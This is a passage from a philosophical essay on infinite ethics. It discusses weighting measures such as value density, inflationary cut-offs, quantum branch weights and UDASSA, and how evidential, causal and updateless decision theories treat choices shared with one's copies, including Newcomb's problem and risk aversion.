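where each v is the value of one outcome and each w is its weight. This has the same form as expected value. If a recovery is worth 100 and a death 0, the first drug scores 99 and the second scores 1.

Finite weights don't guarantee a finite score because, as with discounting by distance, the values can grow as fast as the weights shrink. A measure therefore restores expected values only if there is a limit to how good or bad any one outcome can be, or if the weights shrink fast enough to offset the growth in value.

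No measure can give infinitely many copies equal weights that add up to 1, although equal weighting would be the natural choice. If each copy's weight is above zero, however small, the total is infinite, and if each weight is zero, so is the total. There are two alternatives, both with serious drawbacks. The first is to give single copies zero weight and only infinite groups positive weight, just as half of all whole numbers are even although no single number makes up any fraction of the whole. Adding the weights of finitely many groups then still works, but adding infinitely many doesn't. The second is to give some copies more weight than others.

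### Value density

Value density weighs groups rather than individuals. Bostrom starts from any point in space and time and draws a sphere of radius r around it. Let V⁺ be the amount of good inside the sphere and V⁻ the amount of bad. The value density of the world is

k = the limit of (V⁺ − V⁻) / (size of the sphere) as r grows

provided that every starting point gives the same limit. This requires the universe to be roughly uniform on very large scales.

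Unlike a ranking of worlds, k is an ordinary number, so you can multiply it by probabilities. Suppose a creator could either make a world with a density of 5 for certain, or toss a fair coin and make one with a density of 12 on heads and 0 on tails. The gamble has an expected density of 6, so the creator should take it.

The measure is much less useful to anyone who isn't creating a universe. Helping Ayumi doesn't change the value density of an infinite universe or its average welfare, and neither does saving everyone on Earth. Bostrom concludes that value density is useless as a guide to action unless you count all your copies' actions along with your own.

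Even the creator faces problems. On an aggregative view, the amount of good matters, so a large world should be better than a small one with the same positive density of good. Bostrom says that to reflect this, we would have to rank every infinite world with a positive density above every finite world. A tiny chance of creating such an infinite world would then outweigh any finite good, which is the problem of fanaticism again.

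Some worlds have no density. If each day is better than the last by a fixed amount, the average grows without limit. In other worlds, the average never converges. Imagine an immortal who has one good day, then two bad ones, four good ones, eight bad ones, and so on, with each good day worth 1 and each bad day −1. The average is −⅓ at the end of every bad stretch and approaches +⅓ at the ends of successive good stretches. We have no more reason to treat one of these numbers as the value of that life than the other.

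Density works better as a guide to what to expect. Among patients like Ayumi who take the first drug, the share who recover approaches 99 per cent as you count over larger and larger regions. That is a good reason to expect her to recover if she takes it. If you care about her, that is reason enough to choose it, whether or not you think you are improving the average of the universe.

But even this depends on how the regions grow. In relativity, the events within a fixed spacetime interval of you make up an infinite region, because events very far apart can have almost no interval between them if a ray of light could nearly connect them. You need to define a finite region some other way, such as by a distance and a clock time, and in an eternally inflating universe the choice makes a large difference.

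### Cut-offs in an inflating universe

Cosmologists face this difficulty when they try to derive predictions from eternal inflation. They usually apply a cut-off, which means they count only the events on one side of a boundary, calculate their proportions, and see what those proportions approach as the boundary moves later in time. Physicists call the problem of choosing the boundary the measure problem.

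To see the problem, suppose that new pocket universes form in steps, and that the number formed doubles each time. At step n, 2ⁿ "fast" pockets and 2ⁿ "slow" ones form. Each pocket produces one civilization, one step after it forms if it is fast and three steps after if it is slow.

First, use a clock. Stop at step 10 and count the civilizations that have appeared by then. They come from the fast pockets that formed at steps 0 to 9 and the slow pockets that formed at steps 0 to 7:

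fast: 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

slow: 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128 = 255

About 80 per cent of the civilizations are in fast pockets. If you stop at step 100 instead, the odds are still four to one.

We can instead draw the boundary around the pockets that form by step 10 and count the civilization each one produces, however long that takes. There are 2,047 civilizations of each kind, so the odds are even, and they stay even if the boundary is set at any later step.

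Both methods eventually include every civilization in the universe, and both give definite proportions, but the proportions differ because the methods treat pockets near the boundary differently. When the number of pockets doubles at each step, about half of all the pockets so far formed at the latest step, so a large share of the count is always near the boundary. In a universe that grew slowly, that share would shrink over time, and how you treated those pockets would matter little.

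The choice of cut-off can change what you should do. Suppose you don't know whether you live in a fast pocket or a slow one. One project would do 3 units of good in a fast pocket and none in a slow one, and another would do 5 units in a slow pocket and none in a fast one. With the clock, the first project has the higher expected value, 2.4 compared with 1. With the other cut-off, the second project does, 2.5 compared with 1.5.

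Observation can rule out some cut-offs. In a typical model of inflation, the number of pockets grows by a factor of about e^(10^37) every second. If we end the count at a fixed time in seconds, civilizations that appear at a given age of their pocket outnumber those that appear a second later by roughly that factor. We should then expect to live in a universe about as young as it could be while still containing observers. Ours is nearly 14 billion years old and shows no sign of being that young. Many physicists therefore prefer to measure time by how much space has expanded instead of in seconds, which makes the bias towards young universes much weaker.

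These milder clocks still give some odd results. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you will sleep for one step or three, and the number of people in your position doubles at each step. When you fall asleep, you think the two naps are equally likely. But of all the people who wake before the cut-off, about four in five had the short nap. So when you wake, you should apparently be 80 per cent sure that yours was short, even though you have learned only that you woke, which you always knew would happen.

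In 2010, the physicist Raphael Bousso and colleagues argued that a cut-off like this makes sense only if time really ends there, so that some sleepers never wake. Alan Guth and Vitaly Vanchurin replied in 2011 that time can go on forever if we accept that quick results will be over-represented among the experimental results people see. Cosmologists can test a theory of inflation together with a cut-off and reject the pair if its predictions fail, but the basic theory does not determine which cut-off to use.

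### Branch weights in quantum mechanics

On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, the theory does supply weights. If you measure whether an electron's spin is up or down, the state afterwards has two parts:

a × (up) + b × (down)

The coefficients a and b can be complex numbers. The Born rule, which Max Born proposed in 1926, gives the probabilities of the two results as |a|² and |b|², which add up to 1. If a is √0.9 and b is √0.1, you should expect up nine times in ten. Adlam and Barandes (2026) note in *Against Many Worlds* that experiments have confirmed the rule's consequences to as many as 13 decimal places.

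It's less clear what the squares mean if both results happen. Ridley (2025) separates two problems in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*. The "incoherence problem" is that every result seems to occur with probability 1, which leaves nothing to be uncertain about. The "quantitative problem" is to explain why the weights should be the squares rather than other numbers.

Counting branches gives the wrong odds. The example has two results, so counting gives even odds instead of nine to one. Irrelevant events can also change the count. Suppose that whenever the spin is up, a second quantum event splits that branch into three, which differ only in where a speck of dust lands. Counting now gives odds of three to one, although the speck has nothing to do with the electron. With the squares, this split doesn't change the total weight, because the three new branches have weights of 0.3 each, which add up to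 0.9. There is also no exact number of branches to count, because branches form gradually, as parts of the quantum state stop interfering with one another, and their number depends on how finely you divide them.

### Why a rational agent might have to use the Born rule

The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that anyone who chooses rationally in a branching universe must treat the squares as if they were probabilities. The philosopher David Wallace later developed the argument in detail. It starts with preferences between bets and works roughly like this.

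1. Suppose that up and down have equal coefficients. One bet pays you £10 if the result is up, and another pays you £10 if it is down. After you collect your winnings, someone erases every record of the result. Both bets now lead to the same physical state, with one branch where you have £10 and an equal one where you have nothing. If you care only about what the world is like afterwards, you should value the bets equally, so each result counts for one half.
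2. Now suppose that up has a weight of ⅔ and down ⅓. Split the up branch into two equal parts by means of an event you don't care about. You have three branches with equal coefficients, and up occurs in two of them. By the reasoning in step 1 all three count equally, so up counts for ⅔.
3. Any other weight lies between fractions that are as close together as you like, so the same method fixes it too.

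The squares come from step 2. When a branch with coefficient a splits into two equal parts, each part has coefficient a/√2, because quantum evolution preserves the sum of the squares. A branch with coefficient √⅔ therefore splits into two branches with coefficient √⅓, the same as the third branch.

The argument assumes that a rational person doesn't mind whether a branch splits if everybody in it ends up with the same things, and that the person's preferences before a split agree with those of the people they become. Someone who wanted as many happy successors as possible would reject the first assumption, because they would see a split as a gain. Wallace replies that nobody can act on such a preference, because branches split constantly and the number of branches isn't well defined.

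In 2004 the philosopher Hilary Greaves proposed a different reading of the result. If you know that both outcomes will happen, there may be no uncertainty for a probability to describe. The weights could instead measure how much you should care about each of your successors, which Greaves calls a "caring measure". Suppose your successors in the 0.9 branch and the 0.1 branch will both be hungry, and you can arrange either a meal worth 10 units for the first or a feast worth 50 for the second. Multiplying each value by its branch's weight gives 9 for the meal and 5 for the feast, so you should arrange the meal. A gambler who was unsure which outcome would occur would make the same choice, but would treat the weights as probabilities.

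Weighting branches by their squared amplitudes avoids the incoherence problem, but it is hard to see why a successor in a branch with less weight should matter less. That person will be just as hungry, and their experience will feel just as real to them. We can't weight the branches equally instead, because we can't count them, but that doesn't explain why it is fair to care about people in proportion to the squared amplitudes.

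The caring measure also makes it hard to explain how evidence supports a theory. We believe quantum mechanics because experimenters see results about as often as the Born rule predicts. On the many-worlds reading, there are also branches where experimenters saw different frequencies. If a small weight means only that we care less about those branches, it gives us no reason to be surprised at finding ourselves in one, and our records would not obviously support the theory.

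### The case against deriving probabilities from branches

Adlam and Barandes argue that no version of the many-worlds interpretation can account for the Born rule. They start from the difference between a fraction and a probability. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, there is no 43 per cent probability of anything until somebody picks a marble, and even then the figure is right only if the picking isn't biased towards some colours. In the many-worlds interpretation there is no such pick, because all the branches exist and nothing selects one of them as yours.

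They then consider how a physicist might obtain the rule. Adding it to the theory as a basic law would not work, because branches emerge from the quantum state and are not among the theory's basic ingredients. In the same way, you can't derive tables from chemistry and then add a law that all tables are yellow.

Deutsch and Wallace instead derive the rule from principles of rational choice. Deutsch described this as deriving a "tends to" from a "does". Adlam and Barandes reply that you can ask why you should follow these principles. The natural answer is that you will probably do better if you do, but this assumes the notion of probability that the argument is meant to provide. There will always be branches in which people break every rule of good sense and succeed. Adlam and Barandes call such people "Costanza agents", after a character in the comedy *Seinfeld* who does the opposite of what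 his instincts tell him.

Wallace's more concrete answer is that anyone who bets by other odds will accept a set of bets that together are certain to lose money. But in some branches the other bettor behaves bizarrely and doesn't collect, so the loss isn't certain. You can't dismiss those branches as improbable without assuming the Born rule. Wallace suggests that branches of extremely small weight aren't robust enough to count as real structures. Adlam and Barandes reply that this would require a threshold for existence, and that nothing in the theory sets one.

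In this picture, the rule's past success is not enough reason to rely on it, because every possible past leads to every possible future. Whatever you have seen so far, some of your successors will see the pattern continue and others will see it break down. To expect it to continue, you would have to assume that you are heading for one of the branches where it does.

Ridley, who defends many worlds, agrees that recent accounts depend too much on probability theory itself. To fix this, Ridley proposes a version of quantum mechanics that treats both directions of time alike. In this version, the pattern of the Born rule already appears in the quantum state.

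Adlam and Barandes make a strong case that the equations alone don't yield probabilities, so a defender of many worlds has to add some principle about belief or choice. It's less clear that this leaves many worlds worse off than a single world. They justify trusting the symmetries of a picking process by saying that doing so will "with high probability" lead to accurate predictions, which also uses probability to justify probability. Most philosophers accept that if an event has an objective chance of 90 per cent, you should be 90 per cent confident of it, and nobody has derived that from anything more basic. The single-world view still has one advantage, because it includes a chance event to which the principle can apply.

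The caring measure offers a consistent way to weigh your successors' interests. It largely avoids the charge of circularity because it does not imply that you will probably do better. But its defenders still have to persuade someone who sees no reason to adopt Wallace's principles of rationality.

A single agent can shift the weights, whatever they are, but not value density. If you give Ayumi the better drug, the branches in which she recovers will have more weight than if you had given her the other. But the Born rule doesn't solve the problem of infinite space. Each branch may contain infinitely many people, and multiplying their total welfare by the branch's weight still leaves it undefined.

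### Weights from description length

Another measure gives each individual a weight above zero, even if one universe contains infinitely many of them. Finney (2005) described it in *UD + ASSA*, a message to an internet mailing list about the idea that everything exists. People now call it UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* traces the ideas to Wei Dai, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Max Tegmark, among others.

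The first half of the name refers to a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Imagine that you feed such a machine a program made of random zeros and ones, as if by tossing a coin for each digit. The weight of a pattern x is the probability that the machine prints x. Since a particular program of n digits comes up with probability 2^−n,

weight of x = the sum of 2^−n over all programs that print x ≈ 2^−L

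where L is the length of the shortest such program. Each extra digit, or bit, halves a program's contribution, so the shortest programs supply most of the weight. No run of the machine prints two different patterns, so the weights of all patterns add up to no more than 1.

An observer-moment is a slice of someone's experience too brief to contain any noticeable change. According to the absolute self-selection assumption, you should think of your present moment as a random pick from all observer-moments, with those of greater measure more likely to be picked.

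A program could spell out your experience digit by digit, but Finney suspects that a two-part program would usually be much shorter. The first part generates a whole universe from its laws, and the second part finds you in it. The second part works like an address, and people with shorter addresses have more weight.

Suppose that a universe contains an endless row of your copies and that the shortest address is simply a copy's number in the row. The program also needs to know where the number ends, and one standard code for this uses 1 bit for the number 1, 3 bits for 2 and 3, 5 bits for 4 to 7, and so on. The part that generates the universe is the same for everyone, so we can leave it out. The weights are then

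copy 1: ½

copies 2 and 3: ⅛ each, or ¼ together

copies 4 to 7: 1/32 each, or ⅛ together

and so on, for a total of exactly 1. Infinitely many copies have finite weights, and each copy weighs something. If Ayumi is one of the people in such a universe, helping her changes the total by a small but real amount, so the measure ends infinitarian paralysis, at least if there is a limit to how good or bad a single moment can be.

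The measure also reduces the influence of observers who form by chance after heat death. Specifying a moment 2^N steps in the future usually takes about N bits, so nearly all very late moments have tiny weights. Once a program has located you, though, specifying your first exact duplicate after heat death takes only a few more bits. Chance duplicates could therefore keep a small but non-vanishing share of the weight, however late they appear.

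### Objections to description length

The measure keeps its total finite by giving different weights to copies that have the same experiences and live under the same laws. Copy 2 has only a quarter of copy 1's weight because "2" takes two more bits to write. If a choice gave copy 1 one unit of welfare and took half a unit from each of the infinitely many other copies, it would score ½ − ¼ = ¼, so it would count as an improvement under the measure.

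This problem arises even when the number of copies is finite. If only copies 1 and 2 existed, the first would still have four times the weight of the second. If the measure is read as a rule of belief, each should be 80 per cent sure of being copy 1. Suppose you offer both a bet that wins £1 for copy 1 and loses £3 for copy 2. Each values the bet at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3, or 20 pence, so both accept, and between them they lose £2 every time.

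Real people aren't arranged in numbered rows, and nobody knows their shortest addresses. The shortest program might locate people by their coordinates, by the brightness of the nearest star, or by some property that no human would think of, and each method would give more weight to different people. The program might not have separate parts for the universe and the address. Finney admits that the weights are uncomputable, meaning that no procedure can calculate them exactly, but thinks that we can approximate them well enough. However, finding a short program for a pattern never shows that there isn't a shorter one. Expected value is hard to calculate in ordinary decisions too, but a rough estimate of the chance of rain is still useful there, while a guess at the shortest description of a person is much closer to invention.

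The weights also depend on which universal machine you choose. Any such machine can imitate any other, given a suitable translation program. If the translation takes c bits, descriptions on the first machine are at most c bits longer than on the second. The choice of machine can therefore change a weight by at most a constant factor, which Finney regards as a strength. But that factor can be as large as 2^c, which is about a thousand for c = 10 and about 10^30 for c = 100. For the row of copies, you could easily design a machine that gives "2" the shortest code, and copy 2 would then have the most weight.

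*Realism about the external world* (2026) defends a related theory by relying only on predictions that hold for every universal machine. This is normal practice in the mathematics of description length, whose theorems are true whichever machine you use. The theory predicts what an observer in state x will experience next, using the formula

P(y given x) = P(x followed by y) / P(x)

and its predictions concern mainly observers whose states contain a large amount of information. *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017), which sets out an earlier version, makes a more limited claim. There the predictions don't depend on the machine as long as it belongs to a certain infinite subset of universal machines.

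This restriction makes sense for prediction, because a long enough series of observations can outweigh a constant factor. It doesn't help with the two copies, because they have made the same observations, and no amount of shared data will correct a machine that happens to favour one of them. The claim that copy 1 matters four times as much as copy 2 depends on the machine, so anyone who keeps only the machine-independent results has to give it up.

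### Fact, belief or preference

In each of these measures, a weight might be a fact about the world, a rule for what to believe, or a statement of what somebody cares about. The formulas don't determine which it is, and the answer affects what you should do.

*Law without law* (2017) treats its weights as facts about chance, not as the observer's degrees of belief. On this view, there is a right answer to whether someone will wake up as a computer simulation of their own brain, and it depends on how simple the simulated states are to describe. If measures are facts of this kind, people should use the same weights whatever their values, and anyone who ignores them makes a mistake, like someone who ignores the odds on a roulette wheel.

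The evidence for this view is much better for some measures than for others. Laboratories constantly test the Born rule's squared amplitudes, whatever the squares mean. Cosmologists have rejected some cut-offs because they led to false predictions. But if copy 1 had four times as much "existence" as copy 2, neither would feel or measure any difference. Treating description length as factual also leads to strange advice. If a person's location has a shorter description beside a unique landmark, moving Ayumi next to one would make her pain matter more, though it would hurt no more than before.

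If a measure is a rule of belief, it determines how confident you should be about where you are or what you will see, and you use your values to decide what to do given those beliefs. This is enough for the choice between the two drugs, and value density works best when the measure is understood this way. Adlam and Barandes think their objection applies here too. In their view, without a selection process, no weights over branches, pocket universes or simulations are rationally compelling. You might still need some rule to get on with life, but someone who used a different rule wouldn't have made an error.

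The answer you think most likely when you weight by copies may also not be the answer you should give. *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007), an exchange between Wei Dai and Hal Finney, describes such a case. Someone has scanned your brain and is running it on a computer. They roll a ten-sided die and promise to support your family if you guess correctly whether it landed on zero. If it did, they make 90 more copies of you before you answer, and all 91 give the same answer. Weighted by copies, a zero counts for 1/10 × 91 = 9.1 and the other results for 9/10 × 1 = 0.9. If you regard yourself as randomly chosen from these copies, you should be 91 per cent sure that the die landed on zero. Yet if you answer "not zero", your family gets the support nine times out of ten.

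Dai concludes that you should answer "not zero", since the number of copies makes no difference to your family. Finney agrees that you would choose by "the measure of the outcomes that you care about". He suggests that most people would do so even if the 91 were different people, although it would then seem compelling to think you were in the larger group.

The third answer is that a measure represents how much someone cares about each copy. Greaves interprets the Born rule this way, and some people who like UDASSA interpret it the same way. On this view, the arbitrary choice of machine is less of a problem, because two people who use different machines just have different priorities. You can also reject any weights you don't endorse on reflection. If you can't bring yourself to care more about copy 1 than copy 2, that is reason enough not to use a measure that gives copy 1 more weight.

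If the weights of branches only express how much we care about them, they can't show that anyone is wrong about the world. A gambler might stake the family home on a quantum lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of winning because she cares only about the branch where she wins. Deutsch and Wallace would call her irrational, but she can reply that she doesn't share their preferences. We could still criticize her on moral grounds for neglecting nearly all of her successors and their families. An impartial person might raise the same objection against anyone who cares less about people in branches with less weight. Even if you care about the branches where Ayumi recovers in proportion to their weight, you also need a rule of belief to decide whether to expect to see her recover.

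## Deciding when one's copies decide alike

A single person can't change the value density of an infinite universe, but infinitely many people could. In a big world, infinitely many copies of you may be deciding whether to help infinitely many copies of Ayumi. Your decision doesn't cause theirs, but if they reason as you do, it is evidence about what they decide. Decision theorists disagree about whether such evidence should affect what you do.

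### Newcomb's problem

The disagreement goes back to a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. You face two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already predicted your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

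Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good you should expect the world to be, given that you do it. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected winnings are

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

so you should take one box. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would cause, and nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box. If p is the probability that the million is there, one box is worth $1,000,000p and both are worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is. Philosophers say that it "dominates" taking one.

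People who take one box usually leave with a million, and they ask those who take both why they aren't rich. David Lewis, who favoured taking both, replied that he never had the chance to be rich, because his opaque box was already empty when he chose. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) cites a survey which found that about 30 per cent of professional philosophers would take both boxes and about 20 per cent would take one. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still describes evidential and causal decision theory as the two most influential schools.

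A standard objection to the evidential theory involves a gene that causes both throat abscesses and a craving for chewing gum. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99 per cent of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing gum lowers the death rate in both groups, but people who chew it die more often overall because most of them have the gene. The evidential theory seems to imply that you should refuse gum to avoid bad news about your genes, which is absurd.

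Evidential theorists reply that the gene affects your choice through the craving. Once you notice the craving, you already have evidence that you carry the gene, and chewing adds nothing to it. A causal theorist could say the same about copies. Your wish to help Ayumi is already evidence that your copies have the same wish, so your decision gives you no further evidence about them. Wilkinson answers in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (2022) that your copies also resemble you in how they respond to their wishes, and you find out how you respond only when you choose.

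### Games against copies

In a game that Oesterheld adapts from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, 20 people who care only about their own money must each choose to cooperate or defect, without talking to one another. Cooperating gives each of the other 19 players $2, and defecting gives the defector $5. Everyone receives $38 if they all cooperate and $5 if they all defect, but each player gets $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do.

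Suppose that the other 19 players are exact copies of you in identical rooms, and that nothing random happens in your brains. All 20 of you will then make the same choice, so you will get $38 if you cooperate and $5 if you defect. According to the evidential theory, you should cooperate. A causal theorist will still defect, because if your copies are going to cooperate, defecting would get you $43.

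The evidential argument can work even if the players aren't exact copies. Cooperating costs you $5, so it is worthwhile if it raises the number of other cooperators you expect by more than two and a half. For that, your estimate of each player's chance of cooperating has to rise by about 13 percentage points. With more players, a weaker link is enough. If a billion other people were playing and your cooperation raised your estimate of each one's chance by one percentage point, you would expect ten million more cooperators.

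### Class action

Bostrom applies this idea to infinite worlds and calls it "class action". He writes "YOU" for the collection of all your copies. Although you can do only a finite amount of good, YOU can do an infinite amount, which can change the value density of the world.

Suppose space and time contain, on average, one copy of you facing this choice in every block of some enormous size. Everything else in a block is worth 500 units, and helping Ayumi is worth 10. If all your copies walk on, the density of value is 500 units per block. If they all help, it is 510. If only you help, it stays at 500.

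The evidential theory gives you a reason to act as a member of this group. Perhaps you think 90 per cent of your copies will help if you do, and only 20 per cent if you don't. The expected density is then 509 if you help and 502 if you walk on. A much weaker link would still favour helping, since the expected density would rise by 0.1 even if your choice raised the share of copies you expect to help by only one percentage point.

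Ordinary addition would miss this difference, so class action works only together with density or hyperreal numbers.

Class action also needs a limit on how large an infinite value can be. Bostrom mainly hopes that class action will reduce fanaticism. Without it, your most likely way to affect an infinite amount of value is something far-fetched, such as a future technology for creating infinitely many people. Class action links saving a drowning child to the rescue of infinitely many other children. This link is much stronger than any link to the far-fetched scenario, so the ordinary reason to save the child outweighs the far-fetched one.

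Far-fetched scenarios can still dominate, however, if they involve larger infinities. If there are ω blocks, where ω is an infinite hyperreal number, a good deed by all your copies adds 10ω. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a good worth ω² has an expected value of ω²/10¹², which is larger than any finite multiple of ω. To prevent this, Bostrom suggests ignoring all possibilities that involve these higher-order infinities. This is the same sort of unprincipled fix as ignoring infinite worlds altogether, though he expects it to distort fewer real decisions.

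Causal theorists have the more basic objection that the extra 10 units per block come from rescues by other people, who would do the same whatever you did. Bostrom allows that a causal theorist could adopt class action as a moral principle. Some philosophers similarly judge acts by the rules that would be best if everyone accepted them, without supposing that one person's obedience makes everyone else obey. But it would be odd if this principle were the main reason to pull a child out of the water.

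### Copies who choose otherwise

Class action depends on copies who choose as you do, while the argument for indifference depends on copies who choose differently. Whether both kinds of copies exist depends on how people make decisions.

If your brain state and surroundings determine your choice, every exact copy of you will make the same one. The people who walk past their Ayumis must then differ from you beforehand, perhaps by being in a slightly worse mood. You can infer a lot about your exact copies from your decision, but less about these near copies. If a random quantum event can affect the choice, even copies that are identical until the moment of choice can choose differently.

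In the random case, the strength of the evidence depends on what you already know. If you were certain that two thirds of your copies help, you would learn nothing about the proportion from your own choice, just as you learn nothing about a coin you know to be fair from one toss. But nobody knows this proportion for their own copies. Suppose you think it equally likely that 90 per cent or 50 per cent of your copies help. If you help, the first figure becomes more probable, and you should expect about 76 per cent of your copies to help. If you walk on, you should expect about 57 per cent to help.

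The two arguments are therefore hard to combine. Knutzen argues for indifference by treating the proportion of helpers as a fixed fact that your choice doesn't influence. A causal theorist can agree, and then say that you control only what happens to this Ayumi. An evidential theorist can also agree, but will count your choice as good or bad news about the proportion as long as you don't know it.

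More knowledge can make things worse under the evidential theory, which is awkward for the theory. In another of Oesterheld's examples, you have decided to cooperate in the game with 20 players, but a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting the answers tells you that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Your cooperation is no longer evidence that the others will cooperate, so you defect. The other players hear similar news and do the same. Everyone ends up poorer than if nobody had been told anything.

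Updateless decision theory avoids this result. It holds that you should follow the policy you would have chosen before you learned the news. In the standard example, someone tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they give you $10,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing tails. Similarly, an updateless player ignores the postal worker, because players who all follow that policy can expect better news.

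In a comment on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), Vladimir Nesov describes the agent as an algorithm rather than as one of the people who carry it out. On this view, you don't have to ask how one copy could control another, because a single policy settles what they all do. You would have a reason to help Ayumi as part of that policy even if you knew exactly how many of your copies help. One objection is that once you have seen tails, paying $100 gets you nothing, and most causal and evidential theorists would keep the money.

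Causal theorists can accept part of this reasoning. If someone were going to copy you tonight and make the copies play the game tomorrow, you would have a causal reason to commit yourself today to cooperating, because all the copies would inherit the commitment. That reason doesn't apply to people in distant galaxies, whose brains developed without any influence from yours. But Oesterheld points out that if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, you are constantly splitting into near copies. A commitment you make now would then causally influence the choices of a great many successors.

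### Modal realism as a Newcomb problem

Under Lewis's modal realism, a copy of you does the opposite of what you do. If you save a drowning child, a counterpart in some other world lets a similar child die, and if you don't, a counterpart saves one. Hill argues that this makes your choice a kind of Newcomb problem, with your counterpart in place of the predictor.

| | Counterpart saves a child | Counterpart lets a child die |
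|---|---|---|
| You save the child | Two saved | One saved, one dead |
| You let the child die | One saved, one dead | Two dead |

An evidential theorist expects to end up in the top right or the bottom left of this table. One child lives and one dies in both cases, so the theorist is indifferent between them. A causal theorist compares the two rows within each column. Whatever your counterpart does, one more child lives if you save the one in front of you, so saving dominates. Lewis argued for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so he could have used this causal argument to answer the charge of indifference, but according to Hill he overlooked it.

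Heller had already dismissed this sort of reply. In his view, it doesn't matter why the other child's death is inevitable, only that it is. Hill answers that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem argue the same way. The philosopher John Leslie, for example, imagined a perfectly symmetrical universe in which your double does whatever you do. Leslie thought that if you wanted a bird killed in the other half, you would need only to throw a stone at the one in yours. Anyone who rejects that reasoning in Newcomb's problem should reject it here too.

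The causal argument relies on the claim that if you saved the child, nobody elsewhere would die who would otherwise have lived. This claim is hard to fit into Lewis's own theory, which judges such claims by the most similar possible world where you save the child. No possible world contains all the others, so we can't learn what would happen across all of them by looking at one. Hill therefore adds impossible worlds and ranks them by how badly they violate the laws of logic and metaphysics. Your choice could change your counterpart's only through a mysterious necessary connection between two separate people, which Lewis ruled out. So in the closest worlds your counterpart acts as before, and the claim is true.

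This argument is ingenious, but it relies heavily on impossible worlds. In Newcomb's problem the predictor can make mistakes, so you might really leave with $1,001,000 or with nothing. But if modal realism is true, the set of worlds could not have been different, and the outcomes "two saved" and "two dead" could never occur. One can reasonably doubt whether impossible outcomes can show that one act is better than another. Hill doesn't take a side on Newcomb's problem, and claims only that people who would take both boxes can use the same reasoning to escape indifference.

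An infinite universe poses fewer problems for both theories. Copies of you in distant galaxies choose independently of you, so all four outcomes in the table are possible, and the causal argument for saving the child doesn't rely on impossible worlds. Evidential theorists are also better off, because nothing makes a distant copy compensate for what you do. If your choice is evidence about your copies at all, it suggests that they will do the same.

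### What copies do to risk

If many others decide as you do, that may also change how much risk you should take. Suppose you can either save one life for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. The gamble saves 1.5 lives on average, but a risk-averse person might prefer the certain option because the gamble also has a 50% chance of saving nobody.

Now suppose that 10,000 copies of you face the same choice, that they will all choose as you do, and that their gambles have independent outcomes. If you all choose the sure thing, you save exactly 10,000 people. If you all gamble, you save 15,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 3 × √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 150. The gamble does worse only if the result is more than 33 standard deviations below the average, and the chance of that is less than one in 10²⁰⁰. Hardly anyone is risk-averse enough to choose the sure thing in this case.

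Wilkinson concludes that anyone who accepts evidential decision theory must, in practice, be risk-neutral about moral choices, which means always choosing the option with the highest expected value. Risk aversion is often represented by giving each extra life saved less "utility" than the one before. If the utility of saving v lives is √v, saving one life for certain has a utility of 1, while a ½ chance of saving three has an expected utility of ½ × √3, or about 0.87. If 10,000 copies make the same choice, the sure option has a utility of 100 and the gamble about 122. Two copies are enough to reverse the ranking, with about 1.41 for the sure option and 1.48 for the gamble.

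Some kinds of risk aversion persist with any finite number of copies. One example is the utility function 1 − 2^(−v), which can never exceed 1. With n copies, the sure thing has a utility of 1 − 0.5ⁿ and the gamble has an expected utility of 1 − 0.5625ⁿ, so the sure thing is better however large n is.

Wilkinson therefore relies on the infinite case. If infinitely many copies gamble, then as the region considered grows, the number of lives they save within it will, with probability 1, eventually overtake the number they would have saved by playing safe, and stay ahead. By the expansionist rule for comparing infinite worlds, the gamble is certain to lead to the better world. Even a very cautious person should prefer the better of two certain outcomes. The result is strange for someone with the second utility function, who should play safe with any finite number of copies, even 10¹⁰⁰, but gamble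 with infinitely many.

Nobody is certain that there are infinitely many copies. If there are finitely many, the gamble might be somewhat worse, and if there are infinitely many, it is infinitely better. Wilkinson thinks that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of infinitely many copies is enough to require risk neutrality. Someone whose utility has an upper limit, or who ignores small probabilities, could disagree. Wilkinson replies that such attitudes have bizarre consequences in other cases. That is true, but letting a small chance of an infinite gain settle the matter also has bizarre consequences.

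The argument also assumes that value is additive, that distant people count as much as those nearby, and that more people tend to choose as you do than tend to choose the opposite. If 6,000 of the 10,000 people choose as you do and 4,000 do the reverse, you can expect 13,000 lives saved if you gamble and 12,000 if you play safe. If only 4,000 choose as you do and 6,000 do the reverse, the two totals swap. Wilkinson argues that you know of at least one person who reasons like you, yourself, and that it would be surprising if you were the exception. Oesterheld adds that people can't all be opposites of one another, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C act alike. But there could still be two equally large camps, in which case your choice would give you no evidence about the total.

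I think the assumption about independent luck is the weakest. Suppose the gamble is a new drug, and whether it works depends on a law of chemistry that is the same everywhere. Then all 10,000 copies succeed or all fail, so the result is either 30,000 lives or none. This gamble is as risky as a single one, but on a larger scale. Wilkinson shows that the argument still works for linked outcomes, provided the links fade to nothing with distance. That condition is plausible for the weather on the day of a rescue but not for the laws of nature.

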